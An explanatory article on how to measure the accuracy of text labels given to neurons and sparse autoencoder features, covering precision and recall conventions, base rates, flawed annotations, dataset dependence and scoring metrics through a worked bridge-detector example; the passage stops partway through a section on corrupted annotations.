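# Measuring how accurate a neuron's label is, and how confident to be in it

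## What a neuron label claims and how it can be wrong

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. A neuron is one element of a layer, and its value on a given input is called its activation. Researchers who study the insides of networks want to know which inputs make a neuron's activation high. They usually write the answer as a short text, such as "dog", "legal clauses" or "days of the week". This text is the neuron's label, which many papers call an explanation or a description.

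People draw conclusions from labels, so a wrong one can do harm. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) describes a hypothetical chest X-ray model with a neuron that is labeled as detecting lung opacity but responds to markings specific to one hospital. The model's pneumonia diagnosis seems to rest on this neuron, so a clinician who believes the label will trust the model for a bad reason.

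### Units and where their labels come from

Researchers also label things other than neurons. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" for any part of a network that gives a single number per input. Examples include a weighted sum of many neurons' activations (a "direction" in activation space) and the average or maximum of the values in one channel of an image network. In language models, the input may be a whole passage or a single token (a word or piece of a word). A unit is active when its activation exceeds a stated threshold. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) sets the threshold for neurons at zero, while other work counts only the top few per cent of activations.

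Single neurons are awkward to label because many are polysemantic, that is, they respond to several unrelated things. The usual account is that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over a combination of them. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo the mixing. It is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, an encoder turns the activations x into a much longer list of numbers, the features, by the rule

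f_i(x) = max(0, w_i · x + b_i),

and a decoder tries to rebuild x from that list. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt x and large feature values, so most features stay at zero on any given token. The largest of their autoencoders had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Each feature is a unit, and each needs a label. Features are often cleaner than neurons, but sparsity guarantees nothing.

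Nobody can label units by hand at that scale, so language models do it. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the standard procedure in 2023 for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Software collects the passages on which a unit is most active. A language model, the explainer, reads them and writes a sentence on what they have in common. A second model reads that sentence along with new passages and predicts where the unit will be active. The label's score is the accuracy of those predictions. Other versions of the procedure differ in the details. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the explainer reads up to ten of the most strongly activating examples and five from each quartile of the non-zero activations, and two models from different makers test each other's labels. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026)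 describes the Transluce system as generating several candidate labels and keeping the one with the highest score. *LINE* (2026), a method for image networks, keeps proposing new candidates based on how the earlier ones scored.

### The claim under test

Labeling a neuron "bridge" claims that it is active on all inputs that show a bridge and on no others. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, state this formally. For every input q in a test set, the activation a(q) is above zero if and only if q belongs to the set of strings that the label picks out. If a neuron labeled "years between 2000 and 2003" is inactive on "2001", which the label picks out, they call this a Type I error, and if it is active on "pizza", which the label doesn't pick out, they call this a Type II error. Even this label needs interpreting, since "between"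 may or may not include the two end years; they include them. Labels for real neurons fail in both ways. One neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on a sentence containing "Wednesday" but inactive on one containing "Thursday", and it was also active on a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

The "all" half is easier to overlook, because an explainer given only activating passages has no information about the passages that don't activate the unit. To find texts that should activate a feature but don't, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model a feature's activating texts without any label, asked it for ten similar ones, and checked how many activated the feature. Of 1,347 features that had scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability, 82 (about 6%) activated on half of the new texts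 or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human raters found 79% of the texts that failed to activate the feature indistinguishable from the originals, against 83% for genuine activating texts, which suggests that most of the failed texts should have activated the features. The study left out rare features and those that did not activate on shortened versions of their own examples, so the 6% figure may not hold for those.

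The two errors correspond to two faults in a label. A label is too broad if it covers many inputs that do not activate the unit, and too narrow if the unit is active on many inputs it does not cover. A label can have both faults. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a unit that is active on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Dog" is too narrow because the cat also activates the unit, and "animal" is too broad because the bear, monkey and flamingo do not. Most other failures are forms of these two faults. For example, "river" is too narrow for a polysemantic unit that responds to rivers and violins, and "bird" is too broad for a unit that is active only on birds in flight.

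An all-or-nothing claim treats the unit as either active or inactive and the concept as either present or absent. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) explicitly assume this in *FADE*, along with any given concept being rare, and acknowledge that neither assumption will always hold. Activity can be hard to reduce to yes or no. For example, Templeton and colleagues found a Golden Gate Bridge feature whose strongest activations almost all fall on references to that bridge, while its weaker ones also fall on similar bridges, other monuments and nearby tourist attractions. The label "Golden Gate Bridge" fits well if the threshold for counting the feature as active is high, but is too narrow if the threshold is low.

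A neuron's label describes only which inputs activate it. Testing whether the neuron also influences what the network does next requires experiments that change its activation.

### Ten thousand images and one bridge unit

Suppose a probing dataset, the set of inputs used to compare a unit's activations with a concept, contains 10,000 images, and 100 of them are annotated as showing a bridge. A neuron labeled "bridge" is active on 500 images, including 80 of the 100 annotated as showing a bridge.

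| | Bridge | No bridge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit active | 80 | 420 | 500 |
| Unit inactive | 20 | 9,480 | 9,500 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 100 bridge images, 80 activate the unit, so the label's precision is P(active | concept) = 80/100 = 0.80, where the bar means "given". A user who gives the network new bridge images can expect four in five to activate the unit.

Of the 500 images that activate the unit, 80 show a bridge, so the label's recall, P(concept | active), is 80/500 = 0.16. A user who concludes that an image shows a bridge because the unit is active will be wrong 84% of the time.

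The false-activation rate, P(active | no concept), is 420/9,900, or 4.2%. An image without a bridge seldom activates the unit.

It may look odd that the unit rarely responds to bridgeless images and yet most of its responses are to bridgeless images. The reason is the base rate, the share of all inputs that show the concept, which is 1% here. Images without a bridge outnumber those with one by 99 to 1, so a small fraction of the large group swamps a large fraction of the small one. Write p for the precision, q for the false-activation rate and b for the base rate. Then

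P(concept | active) = pb / (pb + q(1 − b)) = 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.042) = 0.16.

If the unit stays the same and only the mix of images changes, recall rises to 0.95 when half the images show a bridge and falls to 0.019 when one in a thousand does. Recall therefore depends on the probing dataset as much as on the unit, and a figure measured on a dataset full of bridges will mislead anyone who uses the label on ordinary photographs. Even at a recall of 0.16, an activation is informative because it raises the chance of a bridge from 1% to 16%, but that is far from establishing that a bridge is there.

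Accuracy, the share of images on which label and unit agree, is (80 + 9,480)/10,000 = 95.6%. This figure is almost uninformative, because a nonsense label that fitted none of the 10,000 images would score 95.0% by agreeing with the unit on all 9,500 inactive ones. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the problem to the large majority of inputs that neither show the concept nor activate the unit, which dominate the score however well label and unit agree on the rest. The section on choosing a score covers which scores avoid this. In one simulation by Yan and colleagues, the concept is rarer still, present in one input in a thousand. The neuron is active on 90% of the inputs with the concept and on about 5% of the others. Accuracy is 95.1%, yet fewer than 2% of the neuron's activations fall on the concept.

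### Opposite meanings of precision and recall

Readers who know "precision" and "recall" from elsewhere may have expected the two numbers the other way round, as half the literature has them. Precision is the share of positive guesses that are right, and recall is the share of actual positives that the guesses catch. Either the label or the unit can be treated as the guess, and switching between them swaps the two numbers.

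Huang et al. and Oikarinen et al. treat the label as a prediction of the activation. Precision is then the fraction of inputs showing a bridge on which the unit is active, P(active | concept). Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, treat the neuron as a detector of the concept, so precision is the fraction of inputs activating the neuron that show a bridge, P(concept | active). *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (2026) also uses the detector convention, with rules that test several neurons at once. For one rule, 2,900 of the 2,931 inputs that satisfied it had the visual feature in question, a precision of 98.9%. Those 2,900 were 72.5% of all inputs with that feature, which is the rule's recall.

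Neither usage is a mistake. Someone who wants to understand a unit asks how well the label predicts it. Dalal and colleagues want to infer from an activation what the network has detected, so they test the unit instead. Research groups don't always keep to one usage. Yan and colleagues use the detector convention, but the same three people used the other one in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* in the same year. The detector convention is also used for different kinds of unit, including sparse autoencoder features, which Puri and colleagues treat as detectors.

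| Source | Name for P(active given concept), 0.80 in the example | Name for P(concept given active), 0.16 in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues; Oikarinen and colleagues | precision | recall |
| Dalal and colleagues; Yan and colleagues; Puri and colleagues | recall | precision |
| Templeton and colleagues | sensitivity | specificity |

Specificity, in the last row, has two meanings. In medical testing, it is the share of healthy people who test negative. The equivalent here is the share of images without a bridge on which the unit is inactive, which is 95.8%. Templeton and colleagues use the word to mean that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active. In that sense, the bridge unit scores 16%.

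The same phrase can describe opposite faults. Dalal and colleagues report high recall and low precision when a neuron responds to nearly everything its label covers and to much else besides, which means the label is too narrow. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) uses "good recall but poor precision" for labels that are too broad. Its example is a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" covers all of those activations, so recall is high, but it also covers many other uses of the word that don't activate the feature, so precision is low. A reader who confused the two usages might broaden a label that needs narrowing, or the reverse. The bridge label, which is mainly too narrow, has high precision and low recall in Huang and colleagues' usage, but high recall and low precision in Dalal and colleagues' usage.

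From here on, precision means P(active | concept) and recall means P(concept | active), even where a source uses different terms. The false-activation rate has a separate name because it can be low even when recall is very poor, as with the bridge unit. This difference matters later for the "error margin" that Dalal and colleagues attach to a label.

### What there is to be uncertain about

Deciding how confident to be in a neuron's label means answering several questions, and a good answer to one can make it easy to overlook a bad answer to another.

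A label may fit a unit imperfectly. The unit here activated on 420 images without a bridge and did not activate on 20 images with one. These mismatches are facts about the unit, so checking ten million images instead of ten thousand would give a more precise estimate of how often they occur, but wouldn't eliminate them. They leave us uncertain about individual cases, such as whether a particular image that activates the unit contains a bridge.

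The score is also an estimate. A user wants the precision over all the images the network might receive, but the table gives it only for the 100 bridges in the dataset. If the neuron had been active on three more of those bridges, the precision would have been 0.83. Yan and colleagues distinguish the true similarity between unit and concept from its estimate on a probing dataset, and point out that a conditional score such as precision or recall uses only the inputs that meet its condition. The 10,000 images therefore provide a sample of 100 for the bridge label's precision and 500 for its recall. For a concept as rare as the one in their simulation, the same number of images would include about ten relevant inputs. More data reduces this uncertainty.

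Another label may also fit better. If most of the 420 images without bridges show cranes and pylons, "steel lattice" might score much higher than "bridge", and measuring the score of "bridge" more carefully would not reveal this. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *DECODE* that sparse autoencoder features have no correct label to check against, and that different explainers often produce contradictory labels for the same feature. They use agreement among several explainers as a proxy for reliability, but acknowledge that explainers may share the same biases. The label that scores highest on one probing dataset may not score highest on another.

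Published work sometimes conflates these questions. The pipeline in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) writes each label from at most five strongly activating samples and tests it on further samples. It then uses the label's F1, which combines precision and recall, as a "lightweight proxy for description confidence". F1 measures how well the label fits the samples checked. The bridge label has an F1 of 0.27, but we can't tell from that how much the score would change on another 10,000 images, or whether the label "steel lattice" would have scored 0.6.

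## Why annotated datasets are an imperfect ground truth

Every number in the bridge table depends on the concept annotation, the record of which of the 10,000 images show a bridge. In the work that Oikarinen and colleagues compared, annotations came from an existing labeled dataset, human raters, a model that predicts whether a concept is present, or the prompts given to a generative model. Other researchers download images from a search engine and use the search term as the annotation.

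All of these sources contain errors. Raters' random mistakes are fairly easy to correct for, and a later section does so. The errors below are mostly systematic, so more data doesn't average them out, and they can make a label look more or less accurate than it is.

### Missing annotations in curated datasets

Testing labels against annotated images goes back to Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017. They built a dataset, Broden, by merging several image collections in which people had already marked objects, textures and other concepts. For each neuron and concept, the method compares the areas where the neuron is strongly active with the areas annotated with the concept. The score is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both areas divided by the number in at least one. The concept with the highest IoU becomes the neuron's label. If we count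 whole images instead of pixels, the label "bridge" has an IoU of 80/520, or 0.15.

Once people have annotated such a dataset, anyone can test any number of neurons on it. But the score treats a concept as absent from an image if the annotators didn't mark it. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, wanted to measure how often neurons in a scene classifier were active on images without the concept in their label, so they needed images known not to show it. ADE20K has more than 27,000 images of 365 kinds of scene, with objects and their parts outlined, but the researchers found its annotations "still too incomplete" for this purpose. An image without the tag "pillow" may show a pillow that nobody outlined, or one that an annotator called a cushion. If the pillow neuron is active on that image, the score counts a correct activation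 as a false one.

The researchers therefore drew 1,050 ADE20K images at random and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, to select every concept that applied to each image from a list of those being tested. They divided the images into 35 batches of 30 and assigned five workers to each batch. A missing label is now better evidence that a concept is absent, because the workers had "pillow" on the list and chose not to select it. The researchers then used the relabeled images to check the error margins covered in a later section. The article doesn't give the number of annotations the workers added, so we can't tell from it how incomplete ADE20K was.

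The harm from missing annotations depends on which ones are missing. Suppose 100 images in the bridge example show a bridge, but the annotators missed 30 of them at random. Of the 70 recorded bridges, 56 activate the unit, so precision, P(active | concept), is still 0.80. Recall, P(concept | active), falls to 56/500 = 0.112, because the 24 unrecorded bridges that activate the unit now count as activations without a bridge. In general, if a share m of the annotations is missing at random, the measured recall is (1 − m) times the true recall.

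However, annotators probably miss small, distant and half-hidden bridges more often than others, and these may also be the ones that fail to activate the unit. In the extreme case, annotators miss exactly the 20 bridges that leave the unit inactive, and measured precision wrongly rises to 1.00.

| Missing annotations | Recorded bridges | Recorded bridges that activate the unit | Precision | Recall |
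|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 30 at random | 70 | 56 | 0.80 | 0.112 |
| The 20 that leave the unit inactive | 80 | 80 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| 20 that activate the unit | 80 | 60 | 0.75 | 0.12 |

Re-annotating separate random samples of the active and inactive images recorded as bridgeless can show whether annotations are missing. Missing annotations that make the label look more accurate are harder to catch than those that make it look less accurate. When 30 annotations are missing at random, 24 of the 444 active images recorded as bridgeless do show a bridge, so checking 100 of them should turn up about five. The 20 unannotated bridges that inflate precision to 1.00 are scattered among 9,500 inactive images, and a random sample of 500 has about a one-in-three chance of containing none of them.

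### Search terms as annotations

The re-annotation was a late step in a larger experiment. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) first reported the experiment in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, and the 2026 article extends it. They fine-tuned ResNet50V2, a standard image network, on 6,187 ADE20K images to recognise ten kinds of scene, such as bathrooms, kitchens and highways. The network classified about 86% of validation images correctly. They then set out to label the 64 neurons in its last hidden layer.

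For each neuron, they ran 1,370 ADE20K images through the network. Images that activated the neuron to at least 80% of its maximum were the positives, and those that activated it to at most 20% were the negatives. A technique called concept induction then searched for a description that fits the positives but not the negatives. It uses formal logic and a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia, to which the researchers linked each image through the names of its annotated objects. Some labels are a single class, such as "cross_walk", and others, such as "footboard, chain", require two things at once. The program ranks descriptions by their coverage:

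coverage = (positives that fit + negatives that don't fit) / (all positives and negatives).

To test a label, the researchers searched for it on Google Images and collected up to 200 of the first results. They called the label confirmed if at least 80% of the images in a first batch activated the neuron, regardless of how often images from other searches activated it. The neuron labeled "cross_walk" was active on 165 of 186 crosswalk images (88.7%), compared with 28.9% of the images found with other labels.

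It isn't entirely clear when a neuron counts as active here. One table caption in the journal article sets the threshold at 80% of the neuron's maximum activation, but another table there gives nearly all the same percentages for any activation above zero. The threshold is probably zero, since the equivalent caption in the conference version of *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* has no 80% condition.

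The researchers also labeled the neurons in two other ways. CLIP-Dissect chooses a label from 20,000 common English words using CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. GPT-4 read the object tags of the positives and of one negative image per scene class, and proposed what set the positives apart. The last column of the table counts the labels whose search results activated the neuron less often than the other images did.

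| Method | Neurons labeled and tested | Labels confirmed | Distinct confirmed labels | Labels that did worse than the other images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | 50 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 48 | 8 | 5 | 31 |
| GPT-4 | 50 | 27 | 14 | 4 |

Dalal and colleagues conclude that concept induction did best, partly because it produced the most distinct labels. If we count neurons instead, GPT-4 did better, with broad labels such as "Street Scene" and "Bathroom" that are close to the categories the network learned to tell apart. Neither count reflects false activations. The neuron labeled "central_reservation", the strip that divides a highway, was active on 95.5% of the label's own images and 85.0% of all the others, yet the label still passed. The researchers also ran a statistical test on held-out images to check whether activations were higher on a label's own images. Only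 one of the 20 confirmed concept-induction labels failed this test. It was "building", where 81.0% of the label's own images and 73.4% of the others activated the neuron.

Thirty of the 50 concept-induction labels failed the first test. None of the 87 images found with "paper_towels, jar" activated the neuron with that label, and only 5.7% of the "fire_hydrant" images activated the "fire_hydrant" neuron. Yet these two labels had coverages of 0.999 and 0.990. Coverage is a form of accuracy, so it has the weakness shown in the bridge example.

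Other failures may come from the search term. Only 21.0% of the images found by searching for "sideboard", the label for neuron 62, activated the neuron, compared with 83.6% for "buffet", which can mean the same piece of furniture. But a search for "buffet" probably also returns many images of food laid out in dining rooms, and GPT-4's label for this neuron, "Dining Room", reached 95.0%. "Buffet" may therefore have passed for a reason that has little to do with furniture. The researchers also display some of the crosswalk images that failed to activate the crosswalk neuron. Most of these are computer-generated, and one shows mainly sky and a crosswalk sign.

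Search terms are even less reliable for showing that a concept is absent. The study treats an image found with one label as not showing any other label's concept. A photograph found by searching for "skyscraper" is thus treated as not showing a building, so some of the "building" neuron's activations that were counted as false must be correct. Street photographs found with "fire_hydrant" may also show crosswalks.

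A researcher can detect both problems by looking at 50 images found with the label and 50 others that activate the neuron, and recording whether the concept is visible in each. Repeating the search with a synonym also helps. If two names for the same object give scores of 21% and 84%, the score depends on the search engine as much as on the neuron.

### Pseudo-labels from image-text models

CLIP and a similar model called SigLIP can annotate a whole dataset without human help. The model scores how well a word such as "bridge" fits each image, and a threshold turns the score into a yes or a no. Every image is annotated for every concept, so a missing annotation can't be mistaken for a no. But each annotation is a prediction by a second neural network, and when a concept is rare, even a low rate of false positives can mean that many of the images marked yes don't contain it.

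Suppose the image-text model correctly labels 95 of the 100 bridges but also mislabels 198 (2%) of the 9,900 other images as bridges. Two thirds of the 293 images it labels as bridges then show something else. If these mistakes are unrelated to whether the unit activates, the unit activates on about 8 of the 198 mislabelled images and 76 of the 95 real bridges. The measured precision is 84/293 = 0.29, although the true figure is 0.80. Recall hardly changes, at 0.17.

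However, the annotation mistakes may well be correlated with the unit's activations, because two networks trained on similar photographs can make the same mistakes. Suppose all 198 wrongly annotated images show cranes and pylons that also activate the unit. Measured precision is then 274/293 = 0.94, and measured recall is 274/500 = 0.55, more than three times its true value. A tester would conclude that "bridge" is a fairly good label, when in fact the unit and the image-text model are making the same mistake.

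The CLIP-Dissect results above are weaker evidence against CLIP than they seem. For example, CLIP-Dissect labeled neuron 48 "bedroom", although only 8.9% of bedroom images activated it, compared with 60.2% of other images. Concept induction labeled the same neuron "road" and GPT-4 labeled it "Urban Street Scene", and nearly all the images found with those terms activated it. CLIP-Dissect is supposed to choose words whose CLIP scores are high on the images that strongly activate the neuron. Ordinary pseudo-label errors shouldn't so often lead it to words whose images activate the neuron less than average, so something may have gone wrong in how the researchers applied the method.

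People can check pseudo-labels by looking at a sample of the images that the model labels as showing a bridge, again split by whether they activate the unit. If the mistakes are independent of the unit, they will be much more common among the inactive images, since most images of real bridges activate it. In the shared-mistake case, 198 of the 274 active images (72%) show no bridge, while all 19 inactive images show one.

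### Prompts as annotations

A tester can use an image generator to make any number of bridge pictures, with the prompt as their annotation. The tester then compares the unit's activations on these pictures with its activations on an ordinary dataset, which stands in for images without a bridge. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that such annotations are incomplete by construction, because an image counts as showing a bridge only if the generator made it from the prompt. Any photo of a real bridge in the ordinary dataset is therefore labeled as not showing one.

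Suppose the tester generates 100 images of bridges, 80 of which activate the unit, and uses the 10,000 images as the comparison set. Precision is 0.80. The false-activation rate is 500/10,000 = 5.0% instead of 4.2%, a small error. Recall becomes meaningless because the tester can raise it by generating more images. It is 80/580 = 0.14 with 100 generated images and 800/1,300 = 0.62 with 1,000. In practice, the scores that remain usable are those that compare the unit's response to the generated images with its response to everything else.

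Those scores favour labels that are too narrow. Suppose the unit responds to steel lattices of all kinds, and the candidate labels are "suspension bridge" and "steel lattice". The comparison set is the same for both, so both have a false-activation rate of 5.0%, and "suspension bridge" isn't penalised for leaving out cranes and pylons. Only the generated images can separate the two labels. If every suspension bridge activates the unit and a few unusual lattices don't, "suspension bridge" scores higher. Even if every lattice activates the unit, the labels only tie. With complete annotations, the cranes and pylons would count against "suspension bridge" and in favour of "steel lattice".

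One partial remedy is to generate the negatives as well. Das, Dalal and Hitzler (2025), in *Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis on Labeled Text Data*, did this for 53 neurons in a network that sorts news stories by topic. For each neuron, GPT-4 wrote 20 sentences containing the concepts in the label and 20 without them. In the first half of the sentences, 31 of the 53 neurons activated on at least 80% of those matching their label, and 25 of the 31 did so again in the second half. Each half had only ten matching sentences per neuron, so one sentence changes a neuron's result by ten percentage points. Written negatives solve the problem of unrecorded examples, provided GPT-4 followed its instructions. But they can't show that a label is too narrow unless some of them contain the other things that activate the neuron.

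To check for this, a tester can take the images in the comparison set that activate the unit most strongly and ask a judge, human or model, which candidate label fits each one. "Suspension bridge" will fit few of them. The tester should also try some real photographs of the concept, since the crosswalk neuron's poor response to computer-generated pictures suggests that a unit may fail to respond to an image because of the image's style.

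### Concepts missing from the vocabulary

A method that chooses labels from a list returns the best entry on the list, even if the right concept isn't there. Dalal and colleagues raise this objection to CLIP-Dissect, which uses a list of 20,000 common words. They consider the list a poor basis for specialised work such as medical diagnosis, where labels need terms like "cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart). Even for everyday scenes, CLIP-Dissect used only 22 different words to label the 64 neurons, and one was "mississauga", a city in Canada.

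A longer list of candidate labels doesn't necessarily make the chosen label more accurate. Concept induction had two million classes available, but the researchers linked images to them only through annotated objects, never through the name of the scene. This may be why it labeled neuron 20 "fire_hydrant". The neuron activated on 5.7% of images for that label, compared with 68.9% of images for GPT-4's label, "Street Scene" (and 14.3% of images not for "Street Scene"). For neuron 35, the figures were 7.2% for "utensils_canister, body" and 66.7% for GPT-4's "Kitchen". Neither of GPT-4's labels met the 80% standard, but both are clearly closer to what activates the neuron. These neurons seem to respond to whole scenes, which concept induction could describe only by their annotated objects.

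Researchers can look for a concept missing from the list in the activations that a label leaves unexplained, which in the bridge example are the 420 active images without a bridge. They can show a sample of these to a person or model that hasn't seen the list, ask what the images have in common, then add the answer to the list and score it like any other candidate.

### Concepts that occur together

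*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) raises the question of whether a neuron recognises planes or only planes in the sky. If every plane in the dataset is in the air, both labels fit the same images and get the same score. Neither a larger dataset of the same kind nor perfect annotations would tell the two labels apart.

Two labels for the crosswalk neuron scored almost the same on ADE20K. "cross_walk" had a coverage of 0.994, and the third-ranked label, "bushes, bush", had 0.993. This is partly because coverage is a crude score, but also because streets often have both crosswalks and greenery. The difference was much clearer with Google Images, where 88.7% of crosswalk images and 48.1% of bush images activated the neuron.

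The news classifier may have the same problem. Seven of the 25 labels that Das and colleagues confirmed twice consist of Iraq, Baghdad and the Gaza Strip in some order. "World" is one of the four topics the network learned to recognise, so these neurons may respond to foreign news in general, and the labels may just name the places that were most often in the news when the stories were collected. Sentences without those places activated the neurons only 10–20% of the time, but if those sentences were about football or software, a neuron that responds to foreign news would rarely activate on them either. Sentences about other foreign news, such as an election in Peru, would be a better test.

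When two concepts often appear together, you can generally test which one a neuron responds to by using inputs that contain only one of them. For a neuron labeled "bridge" in a dataset where most bridges cross water, those inputs are bridges over dry land and rivers without bridges. Fifty of each will usually be more informative than thousands more bridges over rivers.

### Labels that change with the dataset

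All of these problems show up when researchers label the same neurons with two different datasets. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) used Network Dissection to label a network's neurons with ADE20K and, separately, with Pascal, another annotated image collection. Of the 123 neurons that responded strongly on either dataset, 69 were labeled with very different concepts.

Polysemanticity does not seem to explain why most of these neurons got different labels from the two datasets. If each dataset had picked up a different one of a neuron's several meanings, both labels should fit the neuron, but the researchers found that only 7 of the 69 had an IoU above 0.04 with both. For the other 62, at least one label described the neuron poorly by this standard. The datasets contain different images and annotate different concepts, and either difference could change which concept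 scores highest. In both cases, a label found on a single dataset may describe that dataset as much as the neuron.

Language models have the same problem. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT, an early language model, in which a neuron could seem to represent one simple concept in one collection of text and a different concept in another. In the scene classifier, Dalal and colleagues found that neuron 62's link with "buffet" differed between Google Images and ADE20K. They argue that such differences strengthen their findings because their error margins held up anyway. That may support the error margins, but the differences are still a reason to trust the label less.

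Labeling a neuron on two datasets and scoring both labels on each shows how much the label depends on the dataset. This requires annotating both datasets for both concepts, because a label would score zero on a dataset where nobody annotated its concept. If one label scores higher on both datasets, it is the better choice. If each scores higher only on the dataset it came from, neither describes the neuron in general, and anyone who publishes one should name its dataset.

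## Choosing a score that penalises labels that are too broad or too narrow

A tester with annotations and activations for 10,000 images still has to reduce them to a score. Some popular scores barely change when a label becomes twice as broad, and others barely change when it becomes half as broad, so a label can score well despite being too broad or too narrow.

### Comparing two lists of numbers

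Oikarinen and colleagues found that nearly every published way of testing a label compares two lists with one entry per input. The activation vector, a, records how active the unit is, and the concept vector, c, records whether the input shows the concept, or how likely it is to. A score is any formula that turns a and c into a single number. The researchers call this framework NeuronEval and fit 19 earlier studies into it. The studies differ in the formula, the source of c, the choice of inputs, and whether an entry stands for a whole input or for one pixel or token. The test inputs should exclude those the explainer used to write the label, because the label may fit those better than it fits others.

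In one common method, people look at the images that activate a unit most strongly and judge whether the label fits. In this framework, that measures only recall, P(concept | active), because nobody looks at the images that leave the unit inactive. The method is popular because it takes less work. For the bridge unit, raters would check at most 500 images instead of 10,000. Oikarinen and colleagues knew of no study with human raters that used a score able to detect both labels that are too broad and labels that are too narrow. The framework also covers the procedure that Bills and colleagues introduced for language models, where c is the list of activations that the second model predicts from the label and the score is a correlation.

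Some studies instead compare a label's wording with a "correct" label that people wrote. NeuronEval leaves out these comparisons, and Oikarinen and colleagues distrust them because many units have no single correct description.

### The scores, worked out for the bridge unit

The label "bridge" has a precision, P(active | concept), of 0.80 and a recall of 0.16. F1 is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that leans towards the smaller number:

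F1 = 2 × 80 / (100 + 500) = 0.27

Intersection over union (IoU), the overlap score from Network Dissection, is 80/520 = 0.15 for this label. F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two scores rank any set of labels in the same order. Neither score includes the 9,480 images that don't show a bridge and don't activate the unit. Accuracy counts those images as correct, which raises it to 95.6%.

Pearson correlation measures how closely a and c rise and fall together. It subtracts each list's mean (μ), multiplies the results entry by entry, averages the products and divides by the two standard deviations (σ):

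r = mean[(a − μ_a)(c − μ_c)] / (σ_a σ_c)

The result is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when there is no linear relation. If both lists contain only zeros and ones, it depends only on the four cells of the bridge table:

r = (80 × 9,480 − 20 × 420) / √(100 × 9,900 × 500 × 9,500) = 0.35

Statisticians call this special case the Matthews correlation coefficient, as *On evaluation metrics for medical applications of artificial intelligence* explains. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, prefer it to F1 because it is high only when the prediction does well in all four cells. The two scores can differ widely for common concepts. Suppose a unit is active on 9,500 of the 10,000 images, and a label also fits 9,500 images, but whether it fits an image is unrelated to whether the unit is active. The two groups overlap on about 9,025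 images by chance, so F1 is about 0.95, but the correlation is about zero.

Cosine similarity is the same calculation as correlation without subtracting the means. It gives 80/√(100 × 500) = 0.36 here.

The mean activation difference is the unit's average activation on images that show the concept minus its average on images that don't. If we count active as 1 and inactive as 0, this difference is the precision minus the false-activation rate, or 0.80 − 0.04 = 0.76.

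AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen active input has a higher value in c than a randomly chosen inactive one, with ties counting as half. The bridge label's AUC is 0.58. Many studies swap the roles and measure how often an input with the concept activates the unit more strongly than an input without it. Oikarinen and colleagues call this the inverse AUC. It is 0.88 here if we again count activations as 1 or 0.

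The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is useful when c contains probabilities. The tester lowers a cut-off on c step by step, treats every input above it as showing the concept, and multiplies the precision at each step by the gain in recall. The AUPRC is the sum of these products. Yes-or-no annotations allow only two steps. The first includes the 100 bridges, with a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.16. The second includes every input, which raises recall to 1 and lowers precision to the unit's overall activation rate of 0.05. The AUPRC is therefore 0.16 × 0.80 + 0.84 × 0.05 = 0.17. Yan and colleagues use the name AUPRC for the inverse version of this score, which ranks the inputs by activation.

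Different scoring methods have given the same label for the same unit values from 0.15 to 0.96, so a value of 0.35 means little until we know which method produced it. It is more useful to compare how much each score falls when the label gets worse.

### Six animals

Oikarinen and colleagues start with the pets unit and its six images, of which only the two dogs and the cat activate it.

| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU |
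|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| animal | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Recall gives "animal" the same perfect score as "pet", because every image that activates the unit shows an animal. A researcher who chose labels by recall would drift towards vaguer ones, and no label could score higher than "thing". Precision gives "dog" the same perfect score as "pet", because every dog activates the unit. Only IoU scores "pet" above "animal", "dog" and "thing".

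### Damaging the annotations on purpose

Oikarinen and colleagues checked 18 scores for these weaknesses by taking units with a suitable concept and corrupting the concept vector. In the names of their two tests, "labels" means annotations on inputs.

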